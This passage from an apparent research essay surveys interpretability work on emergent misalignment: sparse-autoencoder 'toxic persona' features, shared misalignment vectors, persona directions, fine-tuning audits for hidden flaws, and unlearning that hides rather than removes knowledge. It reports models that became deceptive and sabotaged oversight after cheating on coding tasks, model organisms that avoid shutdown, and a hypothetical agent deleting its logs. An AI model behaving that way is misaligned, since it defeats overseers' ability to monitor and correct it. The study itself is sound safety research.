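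To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining and ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts. For each of 2.1 million features they calculated

change = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

The researchers kept about 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each, because a feature's activation can increase without causing misalignment. They then selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) later used attribution,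 which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular answer.

Wang and colleagues applied one fixed list of features to every model, so the safe and misaligned models had identical lists but differed in how strongly they activated a few of the features. The ten most important features make up 0.0005% of the list. A fixed list also can't include an entirely new feature created by fine-tuning. Yet among the models studied, the average change in the most relevant features on a single prompt was enough to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. The toxic persona feature sometimes indicated misalignment before the team's behavioural test did.

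This is much closer to evidence about goals than a count of labels is, because the team chose the features for their effect on answers to varied questions. But written answers to single prompts don't show whether the model would work towards a harmful outcome over many steps, or find another route if someone blocked the first. Some of the score could also come from the model talking like a villain. Wang and colleagues also trained models that cheated on real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so a test for cartoonish malice could miss models like them.

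Later work found that different kinds of bad training have much the same effect inside the model. Soligo (2025) took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned responses, which is a vector of 5,120 numbers in a 14-billion-parameter model. The vectors from models misaligned by different training data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, had cosine similarities above 0.8, compared with about 0.014 for two typical random vectors with that many entries. Removing the same vector re-aligned models trained on different datasets.

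Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after training that can cause emergent misalignment. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and for being an assistant became weaker. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a small set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, and tested them against random directions. Extracting the directions first is important because a direction taken from an already misaligned model could be a consequence of the misalignment.

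Some researchers compare two models by training one dictionary of features on both and looking for features that belong to only one model. Part of the apparent difference between the models can come from training the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial example with known answers, in which shared and exclusive features appeared to fire at different rates when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Comparing neurons avoids this problem because fine-tuning doesn't shuffle them, so researchers don't need a dictionary to match them. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is still in the same place after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare its weights directly, though they still need a tool to interpret the change.

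Auditors can also test a model's dispositions without labelling anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used model organisms that showed a flaw, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, only in narrow circumstances. It fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on 450 examples of the assistant openly showing the flaw. For all five flaws, the model that already had the flaw learned to show it in a wide range of circumstances faster than a control model did. This measures how ready a model is to behave in a certain way across situations, which is close to the definition of a goal. However, the auditor has to guess the flaw to write the examples, and needs a sound control model.

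### Suppressed or removed

About 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code in Wang and colleagues' tests, but a model that passes those tests again may still have the tendency.

Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks rather than remove it, which is a reason for caution. The models' scores on a multiple-choice test had fallen, in some cases almost to the 25% expected from guessing. According to 凤凰网, the researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the unlearning training.

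The knowledge was hidden as a by-product of training, not because the models were deliberately underperforming. But a low score looks the same whether the knowledge is missing or suppressed. Shone and Dunlap could tell the difference because they compared individual neurons before and after the training and checked whether the facts were still there. A count of neurons with labels about computer security could mislead in the other direction, because it might hardly change while the model's answers became much worse.

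### Asking a model who it is

The census of Qwen3-8B in the *Neuron Persona Library* looks more relevant to goals than most neuron statistics because it covers how the model describes itself. With one neuron pushed at a time, the model described itself as something other than an AI in 34,220 of its 884,736 final answers. Each neuron was pushed in two directions, with one answer for each, so the 34,220 answers came from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons.

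The pushes were often strong enough to make the model produce nonsense. There were 1,891,603 replies in total, including retries with weaker pushes. About a million were retries, with at most three per push, so at least 38% of the full-strength pushes must have produced nonsense. A further 35,074 of the final replies were off topic, slightly more than the number that claimed another identity. Some of the claimed identities may just be another kind of error caused by the pushes. The use of a single question and unchecked labels adds to this doubt.

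The best argument for taking these replies seriously is that personas matter in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The toxic persona feature also became more active after ordinary fine-tuning, without anyone steering it, and steering it changed the answers to questions about money, health and power. However, the census shows neither effect for its neurons, so the replies may not indicate how a model behaves. A model steered into answering "I am a smallpox virus" might still give sound medical advice in the next reply, and "I am Qwen" might come from a model that deletes its logs at every opportunity.

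To connect these neurons with goals, researchers would have to push them only as strongly as ordinary text does and give the model tasks in which it can bring about different outcomes. If pushing one neuron made the agent in the earlier example destroy its log, the renamed log and the copy, that neuron would be worth studying for its effect on goals, whatever the model called itself.
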